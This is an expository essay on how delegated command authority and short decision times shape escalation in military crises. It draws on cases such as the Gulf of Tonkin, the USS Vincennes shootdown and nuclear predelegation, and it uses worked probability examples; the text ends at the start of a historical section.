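# How delegated command authority and decision speed shape escalation in military crises

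## Who decides to use force in a crisis, and how fast

Delegated command authority is permission for a subordinate to use force within stated limits without asking again. All large armed forces depend on it to some degree. It matters most in an international crisis, when leaders see a real danger of war but would still rather settle the dispute without one. A president may be negotiating while both sides' ships, aircraft and troops are within range of each other, and the officers commanding them may have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Their decisions can cause escalation, an increase in the level or scope of violence in a crisis or war.

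Escalation drew most attention during the Cold War, when strategists feared that a superpower crisis could turn into a war and a conventional war into a nuclear one (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008, *Dangerous Thresholds*). *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988), a study of the US Navy, found that leaders tighten their control in a crisis, but commanders keep substantial authority and in some circumstances may use conventional weapons without asking anyone. Bouchard therefore considered it too simple to assume, as much Cold War writing on escalation did, that leaders take close personal control of their forces once a crisis begins. The same question of how much authority to delegate now applies to software that recommends or selects military responses.

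### From detection to firing

Decision time is the time between a warning or event and the last moment at which a response can still work. Suppose a radar operator on a warship picks up an unidentified aircraft 60 miles away, flying straight towards the ship at 450 miles an hour, or seven and a half miles a minute. If the captain must fire before the aircraft comes within 15 miles, because any closer it may already have launched a missile, the decision time is six minutes. The distances are invented, but the speed is realistic. The Iranian airliner that the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988 was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

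Detection takes seconds and involves no decision about force. Identification takes longer because the crew has to check whether the aircraft is transmitting a civilian or a military code, call the pilot by radio, and compare the flight path with known air routes. The answers may conflict, or the pilot may not reply. Someone then has to judge whether an attack is coming and decide whether to order fire. Who makes that decision depends on how the government has chosen to control its forces.

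Under direct control, leaders can redirect a unit in the middle of an action. The captain reports the aircraft and waits while the fleet and theatre commanders pass the question up, perhaps as far as the head of government, and send the answer back down. Communications have to keep working, and whoever decides has to understand the situation from a brief report. The whole exchange has to finish within six minutes.

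Under indirect control, leaders give orders and rules in advance, and the commander on the scene, such as a captain facing an aircraft, decides whether to use force. Bouchard identified five such instruments in the US forces of the 1980s: the alert system, standing orders, mission orders, contingency plans and rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are standing orders on when, against whom and how a unit may use force. The American peacetime rules he describes rested on self-defence, including "anticipatory" self-defence, which let a commander shoot first at a force that clearly showed hostile intent, meaning that an attack was imminent. Special rules could replace the routine ones during a crisis or near an openly hostile country.

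Predelegation means granting authority before a crisis, to take effect only when stated conditions are met. For example, a government might authorize captains to fire on any military aircraft entering a certain zone if an attack cuts the fleet off from headquarters. Ordinary rules of engagement are also set before a crisis, but they mostly cover self-defence and apply every day. Predelegation usually grants a wider power that leaders would otherwise keep for themselves, which is why the term comes up so often in writing on nuclear weapons.

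| Step | Direct control | Rules of engagement | Predelegation, once its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Crew reports up the chain of command | Crew reports to the captain | Crew reports to the captain |
| Identification | Crew gathers the signs; superiors may ask for more | Captain judges whether the signs show hostile intent | Captain checks that the conditions hold and that the aircraft is a permitted target |
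| Decision | National leaders, or a senior commander they name | Captain | Captain, under the wider authority |
| Firing | Crew, on an order from above | Crew, on the captain's order | Crew, on the captain's order |

Hayes (1989), in *Naval Rules of Engagement*, drew on his experience as a naval officer and on the use of such rules in the Persian Gulf, and concluded that the rules provide a framework but other factors weigh heavily in the decision to use force. One such factor is what the crew believes it is looking at, since a careful rule about hostile intent offers little protection once the crew has misidentified a target. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from an American diplomatic history association, describes such an error. The cruiser was pursuing Iranian gunboats when its operators mistook the airliner's signals for those of an F-14 fighter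 preparing to attack. The airliner's pilots did not respond to several radio challenges, and the cruiser's crew fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

### How long a government takes

A government's own sequence of steps is slower because leaders have to learn of the event, find out what happened, consult, send a message to the other side and wait for a reply. Bouchard's almost minute-by-minute reconstruction of an incident in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964 shows both sequences.

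The destroyer USS Maddox was collecting intelligence off North Vietnam when, at 3:00 in the afternoon, its radar crew detected three torpedo boats closing at high speed. The ship sped up and turned away from the coast. At 3:30 the crew went to battle stations, reported the boats and asked for air support. At 4:05 the gunners fired three shots, as a warning and to find the range, and three minutes later they opened fire in earnest. The Maddox fired first, and the justification was anticipatory self-defence. The boats launched four torpedoes, all of which missed, and broke off about twenty minutes after the firing began. American carrier aircraft attacked them at 4:28, and the commander of the Seventh Fleet then called a halt. Bouchard's account contains no decision by Washington during the 88 minutes between radar contact and the air attack.

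President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers considered the attack only after the shooting had ended, and they concluded that a local North Vietnamese commander might have acted without authority. Johnson ruled out reprisals and told his aides to play the incident down. He used the "hot line", the direct link between Washington and Moscow, to tell the Soviet premier that he hoped North Vietnam would not attack American ships again, and his government sent North Vietnam a protest with a warning. Even the decision to resume the patrol came from subordinates. The fleet commander had ordered Maddox back to its station before his own superiors' order to do so reached him, and a duty officer had drafted the message that Johnson approved on the officer's own initiative.

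Everyone on the American side wanted the patrol to continue, so the order in which they decided did not visibly harm the president's policy. Bouchard uses the term "decoupling" for the opposite case, in which units at the scene act differently from how national leaders would have wanted.

Finding out the facts can take much longer than deciding what to do about them. After the Iran Air shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, announced that the aircraft had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times reported that the official inquiry found it had been flying slower than that, climbing, and inside the corridor. Fogarty (1988) submitted the inquiry's findings, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, on 28 July, 25 days after the event, and the Pentagon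 released its report on 19 August. For almost seven weeks, the official account available to anyone abroad trying to judge American intentions was seriously wrong.

The danger is that officers can begin and finish an exchange of fire before either government understands the first shot, leaving diplomats to deal with the result. Captains and governments can narrow this gap in timing. Turning away from an approaching boat gives a captain some extra minutes, and Bouchard notes that keeping forces apart or deliberately slowing operations makes each side's units less likely to react at once to the other's moves. A captain's time to decide also depends partly on where the government sent the ship.

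### Why armed forces delegate at all

Governments delegate despite this risk partly because leaders who keep every decision become overloaded. Bouchard draws on a finding from studies of large organisations that decisions at the top get worse as the organisation grows larger and more complex. Leaders who try to run a big operation directly soon have more information than they can handle, so they focus on selected parts of it, which may not be the dangerous ones.

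Delegation also makes use of local knowledge, since a captain sees things that never make it into a report, and it saves time, as the six minutes show. Communications can fail through distance, jamming or damage, leaving a unit with only the orders it already holds. Finally, an enemy who could paralyse a whole force by killing its leaders or isolating their headquarters would have a strong reason to try. Giving subordinates authority beforehand reduces that incentive.

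Mission command is a doctrine that sets out how to delegate decisions. US joint doctrine, quoted in *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi 2017), defines it as the "conduct of military operations through decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders". The superior explains the purpose of an operation and leaves the subordinate to work out how to achieve it. The idea comes from the Prussian army, whose commanders could not send explicit orders throughout a battle. An officer normally works under both a mission order, which gives the purpose, and rules of engagement, which limit the use of force.

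Hill and Niemi think that the US Army has overemphasised delegated command. They argue that a fast decision helps only if it is a good one, and that officers differ widely in judgement. Commanders can also compete by slowing an opponent down, as special operations teams have learned to do by controlling the tempo of a raid when they can isolate the target. Modern sensors may also give a distant headquarters a better picture than the unit on the spot has. Hill and Niemi would therefore let the level of decision depend on the circumstances. They favour delegation when speed matters, communications are poor, local conditions are complex or many operations are under way at once, and higher-level control when strategic risk is high, problems are hard or operations are few.

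An international crisis gives leaders strong reasons both to delegate decisions about force and to keep control of them. There may be very little time, and a wrong shot may do more harm than in almost any other setting. This helps explain why Bouchard finds no correct level of delegation. If the rules are too tight, the officer on the scene can't adapt to events, and if they are too loose, leaders have to answer for actions they never considered.

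### Delegated, unauthorised and mistaken action

A commander who surprises national leaders by opening fire is often acting within their orders, though outsiders tend to assume the commander acted alone. Bouchard uses the term "unanticipated authorized actions" for cases in which a commander complies with existing orders but does something national leaders neither specifically ordered nor foresaw. He suggests this usually happens because leaders launch an operation without understanding everything commanders may do to carry it out. Raising the alert level can have the same effect, since even a defence secretary may not know every action that follows from it.

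Unauthorised action is a deliberate breach of orders, and Bouchard considers it extremely rare. An officer may depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, believing this better serves the government's aims, and will then normally report it as soon as possible. An officer who acts out of hostility to the orders tends to conceal it. Vague instructions make it harder to tell whether an action is unauthorised, because a commander can follow the letter of an order while ignoring its known spirit.

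Whether an officer had authority to act is a separate question from whether the officer was right about the facts. Two days after the torpedo boat attack, the crews of Maddox and a second destroyer, USS Turner Joy, defended themselves for hours against an attack that, as Morgan and colleagues note, never took place. American aircraft then struck North Vietnamese naval facilities, and Congress authorised the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

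Mistaken identification calls for better identification, disobedience calls for discipline, and a badly drafted rule that everyone obeyed needs to be rewritten. An adversary may be unable to tell these cases apart. Since modern communications allow leaders to direct small details, the adversary may assume that they ordered whatever happened.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

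Morgan and colleagues define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Under this definition, firing more shots is not always escalation. The sides may disagree about where the thresholds lie, so one of them can escalate without knowing it.

Escalation is deliberate when a government crosses a threshold more or less on purpose, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a government intends the action but not its escalatory effect. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces advanced north through Korea towards the Chinese border and brought China into the war. Later research in Chinese records suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, well short of the border. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the action, as when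 German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940. British bombers struck Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Threats can deter only deliberate escalation, and a government that does not see a threshold needs to be told where it is.

Delegated action fits these categories poorly. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) counts a soldier who uses force against orders as a source of accidental escalation, although the soldier meant to shoot. A captain who fires correctly under the rules, but to the president's dismay, is even harder to classify. Bouchard applies "inadvertent" more widely, to anything national leaders neither ordered nor expected as the likely result of their orders. His definition is more useful for studying delegation because it depends on whether leaders lose control of events, not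 on what the officer at the scene intended.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis inadvertently but argues that inadvertent wars, meaning those that break out without policymakers' authorisation, have been rare. Leaders still have to choose how to respond to a clash that nobody in the capital wanted.

### In the loop and on the loop

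When a machine carries out part of the sequence, a person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. If software on the warship classifies the aircraft as hostile and waits for the captain's order, the captain is in the loop. If the software will fire in thirty seconds unless the captain intervenes, the captain is on the loop.

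Navies had long made a similar distinction in how superiors control human subordinates. Bouchard separates positive control, in which the superior orders each action, from control by negation, in which the subordinate proceeds unless the superior objects. American commanders preferred control by negation when they had to accept direct control. Bouchard also notes that it lets leaders approve an action without understanding what it involves, simply by failing to veto it.

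A machine makes the weakness worse by leaving less time to object. Hill and Niemi consider groups of autonomous weapons that coordinate with one another at machine speed. To correct them in action, a nearby officer would have to process information faster than the system does and pass on the correction without disrupting it, which Hill and Niemi think is highly unlikely. They expect meaningful control to move up to higher levels of command instead. Their 2017 argument is based on how such systems would probably work, not on tests. If they are right, a person formally on the loop may in practice have only indirect control, through the limits set before the system was switched on.

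## Theories of how delegation and short decision time cause escalation

A president who controls warships through standing orders depends on the captains to choose, in unforeseen situations, roughly what the president would have chosen. Bouchard's theory of stratified interaction describes a crisis as several exchanges that run at the same time and only partly influence one another. According to Bouchard, earlier writing on crises mostly left out the dependence on captains and treated a crisis as a single chain of moves and countermoves between two governments, so that every shot either served a leader's plan or meant that the leader had lost control.

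### Bouchard's three levels

Opposing national leaders interact at the political level, major military commands at the strategic level, and the ships, aircraft and troops at the scene at the tactical level. Bouchard expects the interactions at each level to become independent of those at the others when leaders have delegated authority, the crisis is acute and the two sides' forces are "tightly coupled", meaning that each side's units watch the other's closely and react quickly to what they see. For example, a captain who sees on radar that a hostile ship has turned may turn in response without waiting for word from the capital.

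Bouchard built the theory from eight American cases between 1958 and 1987: four crises involving the US Navy and four attacks on its ships by foreign forces. The levels diverged most clearly in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to fight the other, and the two governments were in frequent contact. In the eastern Mediterranean, though, Soviet ships and submarines kept the American carriers within range of their anti-ship missiles, while American ships and aircraft kept the most threatening Soviet vessels in their sights. Whichever navy fired first would probably have gained a large advantage. On 26 October the Soviet squadron began an anti-carrier exercise, and Bouchard thinks the following days may have been the closest the two countries ever came to "hair trigger" readiness for war, at least at sea. Henry Kissinger, who was handling the diplomacy, either did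 not know of the exercise or did not understand how much it threatened the American fleet.

The underlying problem is a security dilemma, in which steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. Bouchard adds that the dilemma can be mild between leaders and acute between their forces, because the two groups have different information. Leaders read diplomatic messages and treat a fleet movement as one sign among many. The American naval commanders in 1973 knew little about the diplomacy and had to judge Soviet intentions by what Soviet ships did.

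Close observation can also calm a crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, both superpowers wanted to stay out of the fighting, and each could watch the other's ships to check the assurances it received on the hot line.

### How leaders lose control

Bouchard counts a case as decoupling only if at least one of seven causes was present and the leaders would have decided differently.

The most common cause was slow or faulty communication, which he found in all eight cases. In 1958 Communist China was shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the US Navy was escorting Nationalist supply convoys. Beijing then announced a ceasefire on condition that the escorts stopped. President Dwight Eisenhower suspended them on 6 October, but his order reached the local commander only after American ships had escorted two more convoys on 7 October. The delay did no harm, though Beijing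 could have taken those convoys as a rejection of its terms.

A fast-moving tactical situation was a factor in five cases. Bouchard's other causes are more varied:

- Leaders may be in no state to decide well. Richard Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal in October 1973, which Bouchard counts as at least a minor factor.
- Orders may be ambiguous. In August 1958 American commanders had no clear instruction on whether to defend the offshore islands, and they sent destroyers to help before one arrived.
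- Orders may be clear but unsuited to the tactical situation.
- Standing rules and plans may contain guidance that does not fit the crisis.
- A commander may deliberately exceed his authority.

His summary of the eight cases lists no instance of unsuitable standing guidance or of deliberate disobedience.

Bouchard argues that leaders can lose control of a clash even while in direct contact with the commander fighting it, if events move faster than they can follow. Suppose a captain reports a missile that will arrive in ninety seconds. The report takes thirty seconds, and a president who asks two questions uses up most of the rest. The captain must then decide what to do, even though the line is still open. In 1987, some engagements between American and Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf were too quick for the White House to direct. Communications helped afterwards, because the president could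 sometimes decide on retaliation within minutes. Faster links therefore seem to shorten the period in which leaders have lost control, but not to prevent it.

Close control from above can create its own danger. In 1973, the White House kept the Sixth Fleet in small, fixed operating areas to avoid sending an aggressive signal. This made the carriers easy to target, so the commanders at sea used their delegated authority to aim at the Soviet ships that threatened them and prepared to shoot first. Nixon and Kissinger were apparently unaware of how intense the manoeuvring had become.

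### Why most clashes stop

Bouchard found that naval forces usually broke off after the first exchange, whereas fighting at sea would tend to grow if delegation readily set off chain reactions. They broke off partly because commanders dislike fighting on terms they have not chosen, and partly because commanders soon reach the limits of their authority. A captain acting in self-defence may sink an attacking boat but may not bomb the port it came from. Once the immediate threat has passed, the captain needs permission to do more.

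Bouchard identified eight factors that limit escalation. Six operate within one side: commanders' reluctance to expose their forces, their general restraint, their compliance with standing orders, leaders' choice of operations that keep forces apart or slow them down, accurate intelligence about who is nearby, and double-checking of first reports. The other two, unwritten rules of crisis behaviour and communication between governments, operate between the sides. Slow operations helped in the Cuban Missile Crisis because a ship stopping merchant vessels has time to ask for instructions. Restraint helped in 1958, when American commanders who had no guidance kept their ships twelve miles from the Chinese mainland, a stricter limit than the president later set.

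Three conditions can weaken these brakes: long frustration with the adversary, a recent attack, and agreement at every level of command that the adversary deserves a response. All three were present on 4 August 1964, when Washington ordered air strikes after a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never took place. American officials had grown steadily more hostile to North Vietnam, and a real attack two days earlier had led them to expect another. Because support for retaliation was broad, nobody thoroughly explored the doubts about the reported attack. The commander at the scene had the strongest doubts and advised against a hasty reaction. President Johnson decided to retaliate before anyone had fully assessed the evidence, so this escalation cannot be blamed on local authority.

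### Six patterns

Bouchard sorted the possible outcomes into six patterns and ranked them by how likely he thought each was in a crisis involving American naval forces.

| Pattern, from most to least likely | What happens | Found in his eight cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel stratified interaction | Units act on their own authority and support their leaders' aims | Yes |
| Momentary decoupling | Leaders lose control briefly and quickly regain it | Yes |
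| Decoupling followed by disengagement | A clash breaks out and local commanders end it before leaders regain control | Yes |
| Inadvertent tactical-level escalation | A clash grows and draws in more forces | No |
| Inadvertent strategic-level escalation | Senior commands widen the fighting without orders from national leaders | No |
| Unified interaction | Leaders directly control what units do | No |

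Bouchard ranks close personal control by leaders last, although much crisis theory recommends it. He thinks the American armed forces are too large and complex for leaders to control so closely.

Whether a local clash spreads depends heavily on whether senior commanders share the fears of the officers at the scene. If they think war is unlikely, they will probably try to contain the fighting. If they already expect war, the clash will seem to confirm it, and they may carry out war plans under authority they already hold. Bouchard thinks an inadvertent war is most likely to start this way and least likely to be started by a general who knows that the government would object.

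His evidence supports the common patterns better than it supports the claim that the dangerous ones are rare. None of the eight cases escalated to war, so he had to infer how the two escalating patterns would work. Even if the cases were a random sample, finding no instance of these patterns in eight would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. All eight cases also involve the same navy, with its own training and rules.

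Bouchard does not apply his definition consistently either. He counts the Tonkin incidents as decoupling followed by disengagement, yet he also finds that the commanders' decisions there did not diverge from the leaders' objectives, and his definition of decoupling requires that divergence. Leaders losing control of commanders is different from commanders taking actions that leaders would have opposed, and only the latter shows that delegation made a crisis worse.

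### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Bouchard explains how a commander can feel pressure to shoot first while the government feels none. The classic account of that pressure is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958). He asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears, when both sides are rational and understand their predicament.

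A simple decision rule helps to show how it might. Suppose a government can either strike now or wait, and believes that there is a probability *p* that the other side is about to attack. If no attack was coming, striking costs *k* more than waiting would have. If an attack was coming, waiting costs *h* more than striking first would have. The expected cost of striking needlessly is (1 − *p*)*k*, and the expected cost of waiting too long is *ph*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

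*ph* > (1 − *p*)*k*, which rearranges to *p* > *k*/(*h* + *k*).

If a needless strike does a government 100 units of harm, and being struck first does it 25 units more harm than striking first, the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is at least 80 per cent likely. If its forces are so exposed that being struck first does 400 units more harm, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Vulnerable weapons can therefore make a government more likely to attack, even though its aims have not changed.

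Each government knows that the other is making a similar calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each sees a 5 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons other than fear of being attacked, and that every 10-percentage-point rise in a side's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked makes it 8 points more likely to attack. Each side's estimate then settles where *p* = 0.05 + 0.8*p*, which is 25 per cent, above the 20 per cent threshold. If each 10-point rise added only 5 points to the chance of attack, the estimate would settle at 10 per cent.

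Fear compounds in this way only when each government is unsure how frightened or exposed the other is. If each knew exactly what the other stood to lose, and both judged the original danger too small to act on, each could rationally wait and expect the other to wait too.

Delegation matters because a captain and a president may differ on how likely an attack must be before they would fire. Suppose both put the extra harm of being hit first at 100. The president, who has to think about a war, puts the harm of a needless attack at 900 and would fire only if the chance of being attacked were above 90 per cent. The captain, who stands to lose the ship and its crew, gives less weight to a distant war and puts that harm at 100, so the captain's threshold is 50 per cent. If both think an attack is 60 per cent likely, the captain fires when the president would not have, without disobeying an order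 or misreading the radar. They may also disagree about the probability, since according to Bouchard, commanders at the scene have tended to see a greater threat than their leaders do. But the caution he found among naval officers suggests that many of them give the wider consequences more weight than this example assumes.

### What a second look is worth

Short decision time affects the probability itself because it limits how much anyone can find out before choosing. Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given outlay, stricter criteria against one generally allow more of the other.

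As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 per cent of the contacts a warship meets are hostile. Its sensor raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the hostile contacts and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and produce 95 alarms, while 9,900 are harmless and produce 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are genuine. Most alarms are false even though the sensor classifies 95 per cent of contacts correctly, because harmless contacts are so much more common.

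If the crew has time for a second, independent check of the same quality, that check confirms about 90 of the 95 hostile contacts and wrongly confirms about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. About 78 per cent of the contacts flagged by both checks are hostile.

| Information when the crew decides | Hostile contacts flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
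| One alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two independent alarms | about 90 | about 25 | 78% |

A captain whose threshold for firing is a 50 per cent likelihood that the contact is hostile should hold fire after one alarm and shoot after two. If the aircraft is too close for a second check, the captain has to decide when that likelihood is 16 per cent. A captain who always fires after one alarm will attack about twenty times as many harmless contacts as one who waits for two. Waiting also has risks, because the second check misses about five hostile contacts that the first one caught, and an attacker may strike during the second check.

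The improvement also depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If an operator has matched the wrong signal to the aircraft on the screen, asking the same operator again adds little information. A second alarm that only repeats the first leaves the figure at 16 per cent, although the crew may feel more confident.

The assumed share of contacts that are hostile matters as much as the sensor's accuracy. If 10 per cent of contacts are hostile instead of 1 per cent, an alarm is correct 68 per cent of the time. A recent attack is a good reason to raise the estimate, but a crew that raises it too far will mistake ordinary traffic for an enemy. This may be why Bouchard found that a recent attack weakens the restraints on escalation.

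### Many units with a small risk each

A government can trust every one of its commanders and still face a serious risk from delegating to all of them, because small individual risks accumulate across a fleet. As another illustration, if each of thirty units has a 1 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack during a crisis, and their errors are independent, the chance that none does is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is therefore about 26 per cent.

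Errors are rarely independent, because units share intelligence, training and rules. If all thirty units depended on the same warning feed and made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of any wrongful attack would fall to 1 per cent, but all thirty would attack together when one happened. The average number of wrongful attacks would still be 0.3 per crisis. Most forces will be somewhere between these extremes. If each unit has a 0.5 per cent chance of an error of its own, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of an error shared by all units, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 14 per cent.

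Correlated errors may carry a greater risk of escalation than independent ones, even though they happen less often. A government can explain a single mistaken attack, apologise and offer compensation, but thirty simultaneous attacks look like the start of a war, and the other side has little reason to wait for an explanation.

One unit's mistake can also make other units more likely to fire by mistake, as when a ship fires in error and its neighbours take the explosion for an enemy attack. The same process can occur between opposing sides when an enemy unit returns fire. A "flash war" between automated systems would be an extreme case.

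### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling showed that loss of control, which leaders would usually rather avoid, can also be a means of pressure. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers, roped together, who are quarrelling at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other in, since both would fall. In another History News Network article, one of a similar pair on a cliff solves this problem by dancing closer and closer to the edge. He only has to show that he will accept a higher risk of an accidental fall than the other person will, not that he would jump.

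Governments can use military crises in the same way. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from winning a dispute and lose 1,000 from a war. Nobody would believe a threat to start the war deliberately. But a deployment that creates a 0.5 per cent chance of war has an expected loss of only 5 units, so the government might well order it if it expects the other side to give way. Sending warships close to an opponent's fleet creates this kind of risk, and giving their captains authority to fire makes the risk more believable because the government could not stop every shot.

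Small risks can add up to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Ten such deployments produce about a 4.9 per cent chance of war and an expected loss of about 49 units, for a prize worth 10. But at each step the government has already survived the earlier risks, so it weighs only the next 0.5 per cent chance of war against the whole prize.

The method also requires leaders to know roughly how much risk they are creating. In 1973 the American government used the Sixth Fleet to signal to Moscow, but Kissinger did not see a threat from the Soviet Navy, so he could not weigh the danger of a naval battle against what the signal might gain. Delegation makes this kind of mistake easier to make, since leaders bargaining in the capital may not know what their commanders are doing to protect themselves.

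### Always, never and civilian control

The problem of the two errors is most severe with nuclear weapons. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes the "always-never dilemma". Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Measures that help with one demand often make the other harder to meet. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control these weapons far more strictly than conventional ones. A system in which generals reliably fired only when they should might meet the first two demands, but it would still leave a decision as important as using nuclear weapons to unelected officers.

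Eisenhower accepted a compromise in an authorization dated 22 May 1957, which allowed the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Eisenhower said he had written parts of the instructions himself. He told his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to brief the commanders concerned so that they all understood the document's letter and spirit in the same way. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

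Feaver and Geers argue that the main benefit of predelegation is protection against decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces. The alternatives have serious defects. The legal line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, but a nuclear attack could kill most of them or cut them off, and few survivors would know the war plans. Passing command automatically down through the Pentagon might be unconstitutional, and if communications came and went, several people might believe they were acting as president. Predelegation keeps legal authority with the elected president, who can set the conditions as narrowly as he likes and retake command once communications return. It also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive every kind of attack.

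One objection to predelegation is that officers who are to act when no orders come from Washington must already have everything they need to issue a valid launch order, including any codes that unlock the weapons. Such an officer could also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Predelegation thus favours "always" (weapons can be launched when authorised) over "never" (they are not launched without authorisation). It also weakens civilian control, and its safety depends on the integrity of the officers who hold the authority. These officers may feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, while civilians might prefer to accept a military loss to avoid escalation. Returning control to the president is simple in principle but would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

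In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. This was a plan to strike first on warning. According to Feaver and Geers, he also came to believe that he had the authority to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington.

Instructions written in advance can also be badly wrong for the war that comes. One American plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or nobody could find him. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Without those changes, an attack by one country could have led to the destruction of the other, even if it had taken no part. This is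 an extreme case of the unsuitable standing guidance that Bouchard describes. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the predelegated authority in 1976, and whether any remains is not public.

Feaver and Geers find predelegation much easier to justify for defensive weapons, such as air defence missiles with nuclear warheads. These missiles are useful only during the few minutes when bombers are within range, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada. A missile fired by mistake would be a disaster, but it would probably not oblige the Soviet Union to retaliate. An offensive weapon would explode on enemy territory and create far greater pressure to escalate.

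Defensive weapons reduce the danger of escalation with the enemy, but they leave the problem of civilian control unsolved and extend it to allied governments. A weapon might explode over an ally that had never agreed to its use. This worried Eisenhower, who raised the weakness of coalitions at a meeting on air defence weapons in June 1958. He cited the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that war is a political act, and said that civil authorities would therefore seek control.

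### The case for delegation

The argument about decapitation also implies that predelegation may make a first strike less tempting. A government that would lose the power to retaliate if a missile hit its headquarters risks a great deal by waiting, but it risks less if its commanders can respond without headquarters. In the earlier example, reducing the extra harm of being struck first from 400 to 100 raises the threshold for attacking from 20 to 50 per cent.

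Predelegation reduces the enemy's incentive to strike at headquarters only if the enemy knows about it. Eisenhower's instructions were top secret, so Moscow could not take them into account. Feaver and Geers point out that revealing some of the policy helps deterrence, but revealing too much shows an opponent how to defeat it. An opponent who learns that several generals can launch on their own may also think an attack more likely, which would increase the reciprocal fear that predelegation was supposed to reduce. Predelegation is therefore stabilising only if the certainty of retaliation deters the enemy more than the generals' judgement worries it.

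Governments can get much of the same benefit without delegating the decision if their weapons and communications can survive an attack. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* appeared in Air Force Magazine alongside a call for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. Submarines and hardened launch sites make waiting less dangerous, so leaders have time to check the alarm. This is probably the better solution where a country can afford it, but it does not help a warship that has six minutes to respond and that a single missile can sink.

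Leaders also may not make better decisions than the people they overrule. Abel (1990), a US Coast Guard lieutenant, warned that presidents and defence secretaries were tempted to use satellite communications to command small units from thousands of miles away. He recounts how Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld once used a microphone in the Pentagon to direct a Navy boat in Beirut harbour, which he didn't know, until a junior officer shouted that the course would take the boat into shallow water at low tide.

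Enemy jamming can also cut distant leaders off, and incoming reports can overwhelm them. Abel cites the British flagship Hermes, which handled an average of 800 written messages a day during the Falklands War. Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, exploited this problem by sending his superiors so many reports that they were busy reading instead of telling him what to do. His tactic protected his freedom of action, but in a crisis it could cause leaders to miss a report they urgently needed to see.

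Officers who expect orders from above may stop using the authority they have. In the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, the commander at the scene had the power to call off the mission and criteria for doing so, but felt obliged to ask permission first. Delegation can also make it easier for leaders to disown an incident. After the invasion of Panama in 1989, the US government could describe the ransacking of the Nicaraguan ambassador's residence as an error made far down the chain of command. An adversary who believes such an explanation has a way to avoid retaliating.

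Abel chose his examples to support the cause he was arguing for, and most of them concern military effectiveness more than escalation. One example instead supports central control, since in it Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger broke off a naval engagement in the Persian Gulf. Bouchard considers it unlikely that leaders could stop a clash that was already escalating, but this case suggests that they can sometimes intervene in time, at least when the fighting is limited.

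Even Abel would keep a few decisions at the top, including the use of weapons of mass destruction and the first use of force against a country with which the United States is at peace. He and the supporters of central control would therefore both let the president decide whether to start a fight, and they differ mainly over how much freedom commanders should have once it has begun. Anticipatory self-defence is hard to classify as either starting a fight or conducting one. The Maddox's first shots in August 1964, for example, were both a defence of the ship and a first use of force against a country with which the United States was not at war.

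## Diplomatic messages that arrived after armies had acted, 1812 to 1914

Governments once delegated command because they had no other way to control distant forces. Before 1866, when engineers completed the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic, a message between London and Washington took two to eight weeks. A commander in North America could win or lose a battle before his government knew he was fighting. By July 1914, telegrams crossed Europe in hours. Three Anglo-American and European crises give mixed evidence on whether faster messages made crises safer, and so on whether slow messages were the main danger of delegated command.

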